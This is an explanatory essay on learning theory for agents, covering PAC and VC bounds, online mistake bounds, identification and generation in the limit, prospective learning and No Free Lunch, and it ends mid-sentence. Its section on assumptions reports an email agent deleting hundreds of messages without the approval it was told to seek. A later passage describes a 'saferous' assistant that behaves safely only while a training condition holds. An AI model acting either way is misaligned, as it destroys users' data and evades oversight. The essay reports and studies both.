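# Learning theory for agents: what is needed beyond classifying i.i.d. data

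## What does the theory of i.i.d. classification prove, and on what assumptions?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a procedure can do on cases it has not seen, given the cases it has. Its best-developed branch, statistical learning theory, goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and Leslie Valiant in 1984. The standard problem is classification, in which a program receives labelled examples, picks a rule, and applies it to new examples from the same source. The examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution.

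An agent, by contrast, gets a single long stream of experience, its actions affect what comes next, and it may face situations unlike any it has seen before. The mathematical theory for agents is less complete. The classification theory is a natural place to start because its central argument fits in a paragraph and nearly every step relies on something an agent lacks.

### Examples, loss and risk

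In spam filtering, a training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a message and y is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. A hypothesis h is a rule that gives every possible message a label. The loss on a message is 1 if the rule labels it wrongly and 0 otherwise. The rule's average loss over the training sample is its empirical error, and its expected loss on a new example drawn from the true distribution D is its risk, L(h). The user cares about risk, but the learner can only measure empirical error.

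These two numbers can differ widely. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes a spam filter that memorises every message the user has marked as spam. Its empirical error is zero, but a spammer can get past it by changing one word. This is overfitting, where a rule fits the sample closely but does badly on new cases. Underfitting is the opposite failure, where none of the available rules is any good. For example, a filter that can only choose whether to flag messages containing the word "free" will do badly on both old and new mail.

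The standard remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules, before looking at the data. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, states the learner's goal as finding a rule whose risk is close to the lowest risk in H. The difference between these two risks is the estimation error. A richer class may contain a better rule, but the learner then needs more data to find it. The choice of H is a form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the same data. The No Free Lunch theorems show that every learner needs such a bias. The simplest method, empirical risk minimisation, picks a rule from H with the fewest errors on the sample.

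### A guarantee for finite classes

Suppose that H is finite and that the problem is realizable, meaning that some rule in H has zero risk. Then

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

training examples are enough for the chosen rule to have risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance of drawing a misleading sample.

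*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) proves the bound in much this way. A rule is bad if its risk is above ε. A bad rule labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent messages without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. Since the class contains a perfect rule, the learner can always find a rule with no errors on the sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ every such rule has risk at most ε.

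For example, a filter might use a list of twenty suspicious words, where each hypothesis selects a subset of the list and flags any message that contains a word from that subset. There are 2^20 such hypotheses, a little over a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 labelled messages. A twenty-first word doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only 14 messages to the bound. Lowering δ to one in ten thousand adds 92. Greater accuracy requires many more messages, since halving ε doubles the bound.

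*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) points out that any algorithm that returns a rule consistent with the sample will do, however it searches. Realizability matters much more. If no rule in H is perfect, because users mislabel mail or the right rule isn't in H, the sample-size bound in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) is (2 ln|H| + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε². For the same million rules, this is about 15,300 messages. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the risk of the learner's rule within 0.05 of the lowest risk in H, which may be high.

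### VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, and a bound that depends on ln|H| does not apply to them. Some of these classes are still easy to learn. For example, suppose each message is scored by the fraction of its characters that are capitals, and the rule with threshold a flags every message that scores a or more. There are infinitely many such rules. The learner can set its threshold at the lowest score of any spam message in the sample, and it then misclassifies only messages that score between the true threshold and its own. Assume that no single score has positive probability, and take the strip of scores just above the true threshold that has total probability ε. The learner's risk exceeds ε only if all m examples miss this strip, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05, 93 examples are enough to bring this probability below δ = 0.01. *A Formal Proof of PAC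 Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) gives a fully rigorous proof for a threshold class of this kind.

Thresholds are easy to learn because they can produce few patterns of labels. For any single point, some threshold labels it 1 and another labels it 0, but for any two points, no threshold labels the lower one 1 and the higher one 0. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, so it is 1 for thresholds. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of classifiers built from the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

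A class is called learnable, or PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct"), if some method and some sample size, depending only on ε and δ, achieve an estimation error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution D. The field's central theorem is that a class of binary classifiers is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits the theorem for the realizable case to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth and notes that the same condition covers noisy data. The number of examples needed in the noisy case grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε². If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size there is a much larger set of points that the class can label in every possible way, so the labels in the sample do not restrict the labels of the remaining points.

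The theorem needs a technical condition on which sets have well-defined probabilities before finite VC dimension implies that every consistent learner, meaning one that always fits its sample, succeeds. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) shows this by constructing a class of VC dimension one and a consistent learner that fails to learn it. Classes used in practice meet the condition. Sterkenburg's reservations matter more in practice. The guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds across the samples that could be drawn, and strictly it gives no probability that the particular rule learned from one sample is accurate. It also covers the worst possible distribution, so it often requires far more data than a real problem needs. And researchers have had little success using it to explain why deep neural networks do well on new data.

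### Where the assumptions enter

The proof assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that the learner does not affect the data, that every example has a correct label, and that errors have no lasting consequences. A spam filter satisfies these assumptions well enough for the theory to be informative. The same mailbox might also have an assistant that runs it for a year, answering some messages, filing or deleting others, and arranging meetings. People already use such assistants. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) calls this use helpful but warns against letting the AI send mail without the user's approval.

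Risk is defined as an average over the same distribution D that produced the sample, so the theory assumes that D stays fixed. Spam changes little from one month to the next, but over a year the assistant's user changes jobs, hires an accountant and falls out with a supplier. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* notes that the statistical guarantees no longer hold once the test cases come from a different distribution. The theorem then puts no limit on how bad the result can be. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had for weeks run an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw on what she called a toy inbox, with instructions to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. When she ran it on her real inbox, it trashed and archived hundreds of messages without asking, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted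 her emails*. Yue said the real inbox was so large that the software had to compress its working text, and that her instruction was lost in the compression. ASCII.jp's *メタの“AI安全性”責任者、AIエージェントにメールを全部消されそうになる* dates her post to 23 February 2026. This is one user's account and diagnosis of one incident, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that weeks of success on one distribution can be a poor guide to performance on another.

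The survival probability is (1 − ε)^m, with m as the exponent, only because the messages are assumed to be independent, which makes each one a new test of the rule. Fifty emails in one thread about one contract are much closer to one test than to fifty, and most of what an assistant handles comes in threads.

The proof also assumes that D stays the same whichever rule the learner uses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states explicitly that supervised learning assumes a distribution its own predictions cannot alter. This is a simplification even for spam filters, since spammers reword their messages to get past whatever filter is in place. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The usual way to formalize this is to replace D with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution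 that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, deploying it shifts the data, and they have to fit it again. An assistant goes through a similar cycle with every message it sends. If it declines enough meetings, people stop inviting it, so the mail it then learns from is partly a result of its own actions.

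Labels do more in the proof than one might notice. When the user marks a message as spam, that one label tests all million rules at once, including the rules that the filter isn't using, and this is why 370 messages can eliminate so many candidates. An assistant that sends a curt refusal sees what follows a curt refusal. Nobody tells it what a friendlier answer would have brought. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as the reason why it is hard to learn the value of a policy other than the one the agent is following: the agent gets no evidence about actions it did not take. (Filters have a mild form of the problem when users never open the spam folder.)

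Finally, risk is an average in which every mistake counts the same and no mistake affects the next message. A filter with a risk of 0.05 misfiles one message in twenty on average, and the user can retrieve it. If the assistant emails the company's salary list to a customer, months of good work afterward can't undo the disclosure. This problem remains even in theories that drop the i.i.d. assumption. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* notes that one can sometimes bound the total number of errors on an arbitrary sequence, but such a bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, and one of them may occur on a pivotal decision.

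### Environments, policies and regret

To state theorems about the assistant, we need a framework in which actions have effects. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. In Leike's formulation, the agent takes an action at each discrete time step t, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For the assistant, an action might be sending a reply or moving a message, an observation is whatever next appears in the mailbox, and the reward could be the user's rating. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

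A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and the latest action and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history. Both depend on the full history, so a customer's reply in November can depend on a promise the assistant made in March.

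The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts, such as the steps in the assistant's year. Theorists who don't want a hard stop instead discount rewards, giving a reward at step t weight γ^t for some γ below 1. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a chosen small share of the total weight is left. With γ = 0.99 and a share of 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps.

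Regret measures how much worse a learner does than a stated comparator. The usual comparator is the best policy for the true environment μ, and the regret of a policy π over m steps is

(highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ).

The comparator is given μ from the start. It is also evaluated on the stream that its own actions produce, which may be very different from the learner's. If the assistant loses an important client by insulting them in its first week, it is compared for the rest of the year with a policy that still has the client.

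Little can be proved without further restrictions on μ, so most work assumes more structure. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. The observation then contains everything relevant about the past, and researchers call it the state. A chess position is nearly a state in this sense, but a mailbox screen isn't, because it doesn't show what the client was told by phone or whether the supplier is about to go bankrupt. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for such missing information. It has a hidden state that changes in response to actions according to fixed probabilities, and the agent sees only observations and rewards that depend on that state. An agent in a POMDP generally needs memory. Leike points out that if the set of hidden states may be infinite, a POMDP can represent any environment,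 because the histories themselves can be the states.

Classification is the special case in which actions are predictions and have no effect on what comes next. The observation is a message, the action is a label, the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the next message is a fresh draw from D regardless of what the filter did. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a slightly wider problem, the contextual bandit, as an MDP with a horizon of one step, in which the current action also has no effect on the next state. The learner in a contextual bandit sees only the reward of the action it chose, which is enough to work out the correct label when there are two labels but often not when there are more.

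In i.i.d. classification, the expected regret of a fixed classifier over m messages is m times its estimation error, if the comparator is the best rule in H. In the realizable case, a filter with a risk of 0.05 has an expected regret of 50 over the next thousand messages. Message 1,001 is the same draw from D whether or not the filter made those mistakes.

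## Can a learner succeed when the data are not independent draws?

A learner that only predicts can do well without independent draws, but some other assumption must limit the data it may face. The oldest results of this kind don't use probabilities.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can identify a language, meaning any set of strings, from examples of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe his setting as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … that the learner knows, and then shows the strings of K one by one. The adversary can choose any order and repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in K. After each string, the learner guesses a language on the list and is not told whether the guess is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses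 are correct from some step onward.

This standard sets no deadline, and the learner may meet it without ever knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who maintains that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't. She ends up with the right answer whatever colour the ravens are, but if they are all black she can never be certain of it. The entry also states that, for a countable list of rival hypotheses, a reliable method exists if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable series of refutable claims joined by "or". A claim is refutable if the data are bound to contradict it whenever it is false. "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition, although no finite number of black swans contradicts it. It is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most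 three are", and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. If the only rival is "all but finitely many swans are black", the learner can succeed by switching hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour.

Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some simple families, such as the languages that finite automata can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show why with a list of sets of integers that contains every one-way arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, …, and every two-way progression, such as …, 2, 5, 8, …. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the learner has to guess "all integers from 0 up", because that would be the right answer if the adversary continued this way forever. Once the learner makes that guess, the adversary shows −1 and carries on upward until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then shows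 −2, and so on. If the learner makes the expected guess at every stage, the stream eventually includes every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often. If at some stage the learner never makes that guess, the adversary keeps counting upward forever, and the learner fails on a one-way progression.

The learner struggles because it sees only members of K. In his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold calls such a stream a text and contrasts it with an informant, which presents strings labeled by whether they belong to the language. With an informant, the learner can name the first language on the list that fits all the data so far. Every wrong language differs from K on some string, and that string eventually appears, so the learner discards each wrong candidate ahead of K and then stays with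 K.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game, with its stream of positive examples, but changed the task. The learner now has to output a string in K that the adversary hasn't shown yet, and it succeeds if every output is valid from some step onward. They assume that every language on the list is infinite, so that new strings never run out. They prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages.

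The arithmetic progressions are easy under the new rules. Once the learner has seen 5 and 8, it can output 11, 14, 17 and so on without knowing which progression the adversary chose, because every progression on the list that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

Other lists leave no such safe choices. If the list contains every progression with any finite set of stray integers added, no unseen number belongs to all the candidates that fit the data. Working down the list and using each language until the data contradict it can also fail, because an early language may contain all of K plus other strings. No string from K will ever contradict that language, so the learner may produce invalid strings forever.

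The solution uses what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A language is critical at a given step if it fits the strings seen so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t the learner finds the last critical language among the first t and outputs an unseen string from it. This works because only finitely many languages come before K on the list. Those that don't contain all of K each lack a string that eventually appears in the data, so after some step none of them fits the data. From then on K is critical, and any critical language later on the list must be a subset of K, so its strings are valid. The learner can do all this by checking whether particular strings belong to particular languages on the list.

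For a finite list of candidates, valid generation requires only a fixed number of distinct examples that depends on nothing but the list. No such number exists for identification, even with two candidates. If they are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that language generation doesn't fundamentally require statistical regularities. This is true of the task they define, but that task requires very little. A program that eventually printed only sentences of the form "I have 412 apples", with a new number each time, would count as generating English in the limit. Their algorithm may also end up generating from ever sparser parts of K. They asked whether some loss of breadth is unavoidable, and two 2024 papers address this question: *Exploring Facets of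 Language Generation in the Limit*, by Charikar and Pabbaraju, and *On the Limits of Language Generation*. The second frames it as a trade-off between hallucination, where the output is invalid, and mode collapse, where it covers only part of the language.

Under the strictest reading of breadth, the learner must eventually be able to produce every string of K and nothing else. The set of strings it can produce then amounts to a guess at K, so the adversary in the arithmetic progression example, who moved from 0 to −1 to −2, defeats it in the same way as before.

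Both tasks still require that the truth is on the list and that every example is genuine. A learner meets the standard if it always succeeds after some unknown step, no matter how long it fails before then.

### Counting mistakes against an adversary

In each round of online learning, the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Every mistake counts, starting from the first round. A spam filter learns this way if the user labels every message after the filter has sorted it. An adversary who knows the learner's method may choose the messages and the labels, as long as the problem is still realizable, meaning that some rule in the hypothesis class H fits all the labels.

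If H is finite, the learner can use the halving algorithm, which keeps all the rules that have made no mistakes so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. It therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For the class of about a million filters built from twenty suspicious words, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes in total, even if a spammer who has read its code writes every message.

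The mistake bound log₂|H| can be far too high. For example, a class might have one rule for each of infinitely many possible messages, with each rule flagging only its own message. The bound is then infinite, but a learner that predicts 0 until it sees its first 1 makes at most one mistake, because the message labeled 1 reveals the rule.

The exact number comes from the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. A Littlestone tree for H is a complete binary tree with an input at each branching point and the labels 0 and 1 on the two edges below it. For every path down from the root, some rule in H must give each input on the path the label on the edge the path takes from it. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are trees of every finite depth.

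If the dimension is d, the adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes by showing the input at the root, declaring the opposite of the learner's prediction, and following that edge to the next input. A learner can also make at most d mistakes. For each new input, it finds the rules that would remain if the label were 0 and those that would remain if it were 1, then predicts the label that leaves the set with the larger dimension. The two sets can't both have dimension d, because placing the new input above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one. Once it reaches zero, the remaining rules agree on every input, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

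The threshold rules from i.i.d. classification, with scores between 0 and 1, show how much harder this setting can be. The adversary starts with a message that scores 1/2. If the learner predicts spam, the adversary declares the message legitimate, so the threshold must be above 1/2. The adversary then shows a message that scores 3/4. If the learner now predicts legitimate, the adversary declares the message spam, which puts the threshold between 1/2 and 3/4, and the next message scores 5/8. Each round halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, but some threshold always fits all the labels so far, so the learner can be wrong every time. Thresholds therefore have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though their VC dimension is only 1.

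With independent draws, 93 messages were enough because few new messages score close to the boundary, whereas here every message does. The adversary decides the labels late, but it could do as well against a deterministic learner by simulating it in advance and fixing the threshold before the first message. However, the adversary needs unlimited precision. If scores come in steps of one thousandth, thresholds can label them in only 1,001 different ways, and the halving algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes.

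### Exponential weights

A real mailbox rarely fits any rule in H perfectly. Without realizability, the number of mistakes may grow forever, so theorists bound the regret instead, usually by treating the candidate rules as experts whose predictions the learner can follow. A deterministic learner can do badly even with two experts, one that always predicts "spam" and one that never does. The adversary can choose the label opposite to each of the learner's predictions, so the learner errs in all T rounds, while the better expert errs in at most half of them.

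The learner therefore has to randomise. Suppose there are N experts, each of which suffers a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The exponential-weights algorithm gives expert i the weight e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is that expert's total loss so far and η is a positive constant, and follows an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its expected regret against the best single expert is at most

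√((T/2) ln N).

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. Hoeffding's lemma shows that a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds, W is at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the total loss of the best expert. Combining these two facts and taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected total loss exceeds L* by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √((8 ln N)/T) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound.

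With 1,000 spam filters as the experts and 10,000 messages, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186, or 0.019 a message. If the best filter makes 300 mistakes, the learner makes at most 486 on average, however the messages arise. Using a million filters raises the bound only to 263. The learner can even handle an infinite list of experts if it gives them unequal starting weights that add up to 1. For an expert with starting weight w, ln(1/w) then replaces ln N in the bound. Mixtures over all computable predictors use such weights.

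The guarantee bounds the algorithm's loss only relative to that of the best expert, which may be bad. The algorithm also has to see every expert's loss in every round, including the losses of experts it didn't follow, which is more than an agent with bandit feedback learns. The comparison uses the stream of messages that actually occurred, so if following another expert would have brought different messages, the bound doesn't cover what would have happened.

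### Learning whenever learning is possible

Modeling a mailbox as an adversary is pessimistic. Another approach is to leave the labeling rule unrestricted and ask which input streams make learning possible. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) lets the inputs X₁, X₂, … come from any stochastic process, meaning any probability distribution over whole sequences, with any dependence between the inputs. The labels are Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) for some fixed, unknown function f*. A learning method is universally consistent under a process if its long-run average loss goes to zero, with probability 1, for every function f* (except non-measurable functions, for which the relevant probabilities may be undefined).

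No method is universally consistent under some processes. Hanneke proposes assuming only that some method is universally consistent under the process at hand. He calls a method optimistically universal if it is universally consistent under every process for which such a method exists.

Whether an optimistically universal method exists depends on what the learner sees after its first n labelled examples. In the inductive setting, the learner fixes its predictor at that point, and Hanneke proved that no method is optimistically universal. In the self-adaptive setting, the learner continues to see new inputs without their labels and may revise its predictor. Hanneke constructed an optimistically universal method for this setting. The same processes are learnable in both settings, but the unlabelled inputs allow a single method to handle all of them.

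Strictly more processes are learnable in the online setting, where the learner also sees each label after predicting it. Hanneke left open whether a single method could handle all of them, and *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) showed that one can.

Blanchard also proved that a condition is sufficient which Hanneke had shown to be necessary. The condition is that, for every division of the input space into countably many cells (again excluding pathological sets), the number of different cells the process visits in its first T steps grows more slowly than T. It is necessary because, if the process kept entering new cells at a steady rate and a coin flip decided each cell's label, the learner would have to guess on each first visit and would be wrong half the time. A filter whose only input is each message's serial number is in this position, since every message falls in its own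 cell. Independent draws satisfy the condition because, for any division, finitely many cells contain all but a tiny share of the probability.

The nearest neighbour method gives a new input the label of the closest earlier one. It succeeds on i.i.d. data, but Blanchard constructed a learnable process on which it fails, because some misleading points are the nearest neighbour of arbitrarily many later inputs. He fixes this by deleting a data point once the learner has used it k times, and any k from 2 upward gives an optimistically universal method. Taking a vote among several neighbours instead doesn't fix the original method unless the number of neighbours grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

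These theorems assume noiseless labels and bounded losses, and they give no rate at which the average loss falls. If losses are unbounded, the only learnable processes are those that visit finitely many points, for which memorising the answers is enough. Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process is learnable, so the optimist has to assume that it is.

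Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, bring the hypothesis class back, for problems with two labels. If H has no infinitely deep Littlestone tree, one method makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable stream. (This is a weaker requirement than finite Littlestone dimension, because a class can have trees of every finite depth and no infinite one.)

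Thresholds do have an infinite tree. Every process is still learnable, meaning that some method tailored to that process has average loss that goes to zero whatever the threshold. But no single method learns every process, because a process can carry out the adversary's binary search at random, and so for any method there is a process on which it keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. The much larger class of all functions does have an optimistically universal method, Blanchard's. This is possible because a larger class makes fewer processes learnable, and the method has to succeed only on those.

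For the richest classes, Hanneke and Wang show that a process is learnable exactly when there is a suitable countable list of experts, each predicting from the current input alone. For every permitted labelling, the average error over n rounds of the best expert among the first iₙ must go to zero as n grows, where ln iₙ grows more slowly than n. The logarithm comes from the regret bound for exponential weights, √((n/2) ln iₙ), which goes to zero when divided by n under exactly this condition. To prove that the condition is sufficient, they use a weighted-majority method that gives expert i a starting weight of 1/(i(i+1)). They also extend their results to labels that no rule in H fits, measuring regret instead of mistakes.

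### When the right answer changes with time

In all the theorems about general processes, the learner aims at a fixed function or compares itself with one. But messages that were spam in March may be welcome in June. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, treat problems in which the best predictor itself changes. Their learner outputs a whole sequence h = (h₁, h₂, …), with one predictor for every time step. The prospective risk of h at time t is its expected long-run loss on future data, given the data so far:

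Rₜ(h) = E[ lim sup (1/τ) Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ) | data up to t ],

where the sum runs over s from t + 1 to t + τ, the loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1, and τ goes to infinity. The "lim sup" is the ordinary limit of the average if there is one, and otherwise the highest level to which the average keeps returning.

A simple example shows why time has to be an input. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Overall, 0s and 1s are equally common, so every predictor that ignores the date has a risk of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and more data doesn't help. A predictor that chooses 0 on odd days and 1 on even days is wrong only 20% of the time. De Silva and colleagues prove more generally that empirical risk minimisation without time as an input does no better than chance on some processes.

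Their own version, prospective empirical risk minimisation, searches over sequences of predictors. It computes each candidate sequence's average loss over the first m observations, takes the largest of these averages over a range of m that ends at the present, and picks the sequence for which this maximum is lowest. They prove that, for a finite family of possible processes, the method's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk under two conditions. The sets of candidate sequences, which grow as data accumulate, must eventually include nearly optimal ones, and the averages on past data must become good estimates of future loss for all candidates at once. The second condition serves much of the purpose of the i.i.d. assumption, since it requires the past to be informative about the future.

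Averaging over an infinite future can also make a predictable process look unpredictable. If a label differs from the previous one with probability 0.9, tomorrow's label is easy to predict but the label a year from now is a coin flip, so the lowest prospective risk is 0.5. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider discounted losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest risk here is 0.357.

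In practice, prospective learning means training an ordinary neural network that receives the time along with each input. De Silva and colleagues encoded time as sines and cosines with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to some maximum. In their simplest experiment, the inputs were numbers from -2 to -1 or from 1 to 2, and the correct label alternated every 20 steps between the number's sign and the opposite sign. They generated 50,000 samples, trained on the first t and tested on the rest, with five random seeds. The risk of the network that received the time fell to about zero. Three methods that did not receive the time did far worse. One retrained on all past data, one updated on the latest eight samples, and one was a Bayesian method for changing tasks. The results were similar on pictures of handwritten digits and of everyday objects, where the labelling cycled through four tasks and chance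 risk was 0.742, and on problems that switched between tasks at random instead of in a fixed cycle.

These experiments show that time is a useful input, but the comparison was easy to win because the three other methods each had to use one predictor for the entire future of a problem whose answer kept reversing. The encoding of time also suited the problem, since one of its sine waves matches the 40-step cycle exactly if the encoding includes periods that long. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, tested how much the encoding matters. On a process that switched every 10 steps, sines and cosines did best and powers of t (t, t², t³, …) did badly. When the inputs and the boundary between the labels drifted steadily upward instead, powers of t did best. The encoding is thus an inductive bias about how the world changes, and a learner with the wrong one can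 fail on a very simple pattern.

In results they describe as preliminary, Bai and colleagues found that a network trained on stored data needed about 250 samples to learn the switching process, while one that saw each sample only once needed nearly ten times as many. Boosted decision trees with time as an input learned faster than the network.

In their last experiment, the learner has to act as well as predict. An agent moves along a track of seven squares with two food patches, only one of which has food at a time. The food switches patches every 10 steps and dwindles after each switch. The agent is never reset, and the best plan is to leave a patch before its food runs out and reach the other just as food appears there. A standard reinforcement learning agent didn't find this plan. An agent trained on prospective risk without the time as an input did better, but left each patch a few steps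 too early. When it was also given the time, its behaviour matched the best plan. The food follows the same schedule whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn the schedule without accounting for any effect of its own actions.

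## Which assumptions make induction possible, and what justifies them?

The guarantees for prediction all depend on an assumption about the data or on a list of candidates fixed in advance. A counting argument is enough to prove that, without either, no learner does better than guessing on average across all possible truths.

### No Free Lunch

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the example of an unknown function f from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. A learner sees that f takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict f(0). Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and f could have any of 19 values at each, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Fixing f(0) leaves 15 free inputs, so each possible value of f(0) is shared by exactly 19^15 of these functions. Any prediction the learner makes is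 therefore right for one in 19 of the functions that fit.

With n inputs, k outputs and m observed inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any new input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes them as a formal version of doubts about induction that go back at least to David Hume.

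The functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the data if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, but f₁ predicts f(0) = 0 and f₂ predicts 9. Most people would guess 0, yet the theory of i.i.d. classification gives no reason to prefer f₁. It belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀, and f₂ belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the sample-size bound for finite classes, which depends on a class only through its size, is the same for both. The second class looks rigged because someone built it from the data, but a learner who had chosen it before seeing the data would have had the same guarantee.

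VC dimension doesn't justify the choice of class either. If every binary classifier in a class has its labels reversed on the same set of inputs, the new class has the same VC dimension, however strange the set is, because the reversal only rearranges the patterns of labels the class can produce. VC bounds limit overfitting in any class with small VC dimension, but they don't show which of those classes contain a good rule.

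Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same point to safety training. They call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, the training data fit "saferous" as well as "safe". An email assistant that asked before every deletion during training may have learned to always ask, or to ask only until the user goes on holiday.

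The counting gives every function equal weight, but Wolpert stresses that the theorems are no reason to believe in such a uniform distribution. He instead draws a lesson about comparing methods such as cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does best on held-out data, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst. Without some assumption about which problems arise, each beats the other equally often. This is because the held-out data are just more observations, and among the functions that fit all the observations, all values at the remaining inputs are still equally common.

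### Learning the bias from past problems

Past success with straight lines doesn't make another straight line more likely, because the counting argument also applies to the series of problems. Suppose the learner has solved a hundred problems with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, has seen the complete function each time, and has found a straight line each time. The next function could be any of 19^19, or about 2 × 10^24. If we number these functions, the series of problems is itself a function from each problem's number to the number of its solution. By the counting argument, each of the 19^19 functions comes next in equally many of the possible continuations of the series.

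Ebtekar and colleagues show that natural selection faces the same obstacle. They imagine an infinite population in which each creature is born with one function and survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. If every function is equally common at the start and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the fourth day, the same rate as pure guessing. Selection produces creatures that can handle new inputs only if the initial population was uneven in the right way. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution began with such a population, because molecules can form simple computing machines by chance, and simple circuits turn up more often than complicated ones.

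This undercuts any defence of a bias based on its past success. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that machine learning succeeds because real datasets and trained models share a low-complexity structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the observation, but point out that using it to justify future predictions assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

### Mixing predictors

A learner needs some bias, but it can spread that bias over a very large number of candidates. Suppose the data are a sequence of bits and a predictor gives a probability to each possible next bit. The probability ν(x) that predictor ν gives to the whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred. Its log loss is −log ν(x). In base 2, a predictor loses 1 bit when it gave probability 0.5 to the bit that occurred, 0.15 bits when it gave 0.9, and 6.6 bits when it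 gave 0.01.

Now take a finite or infinite list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give each a positive weight w(i), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture is

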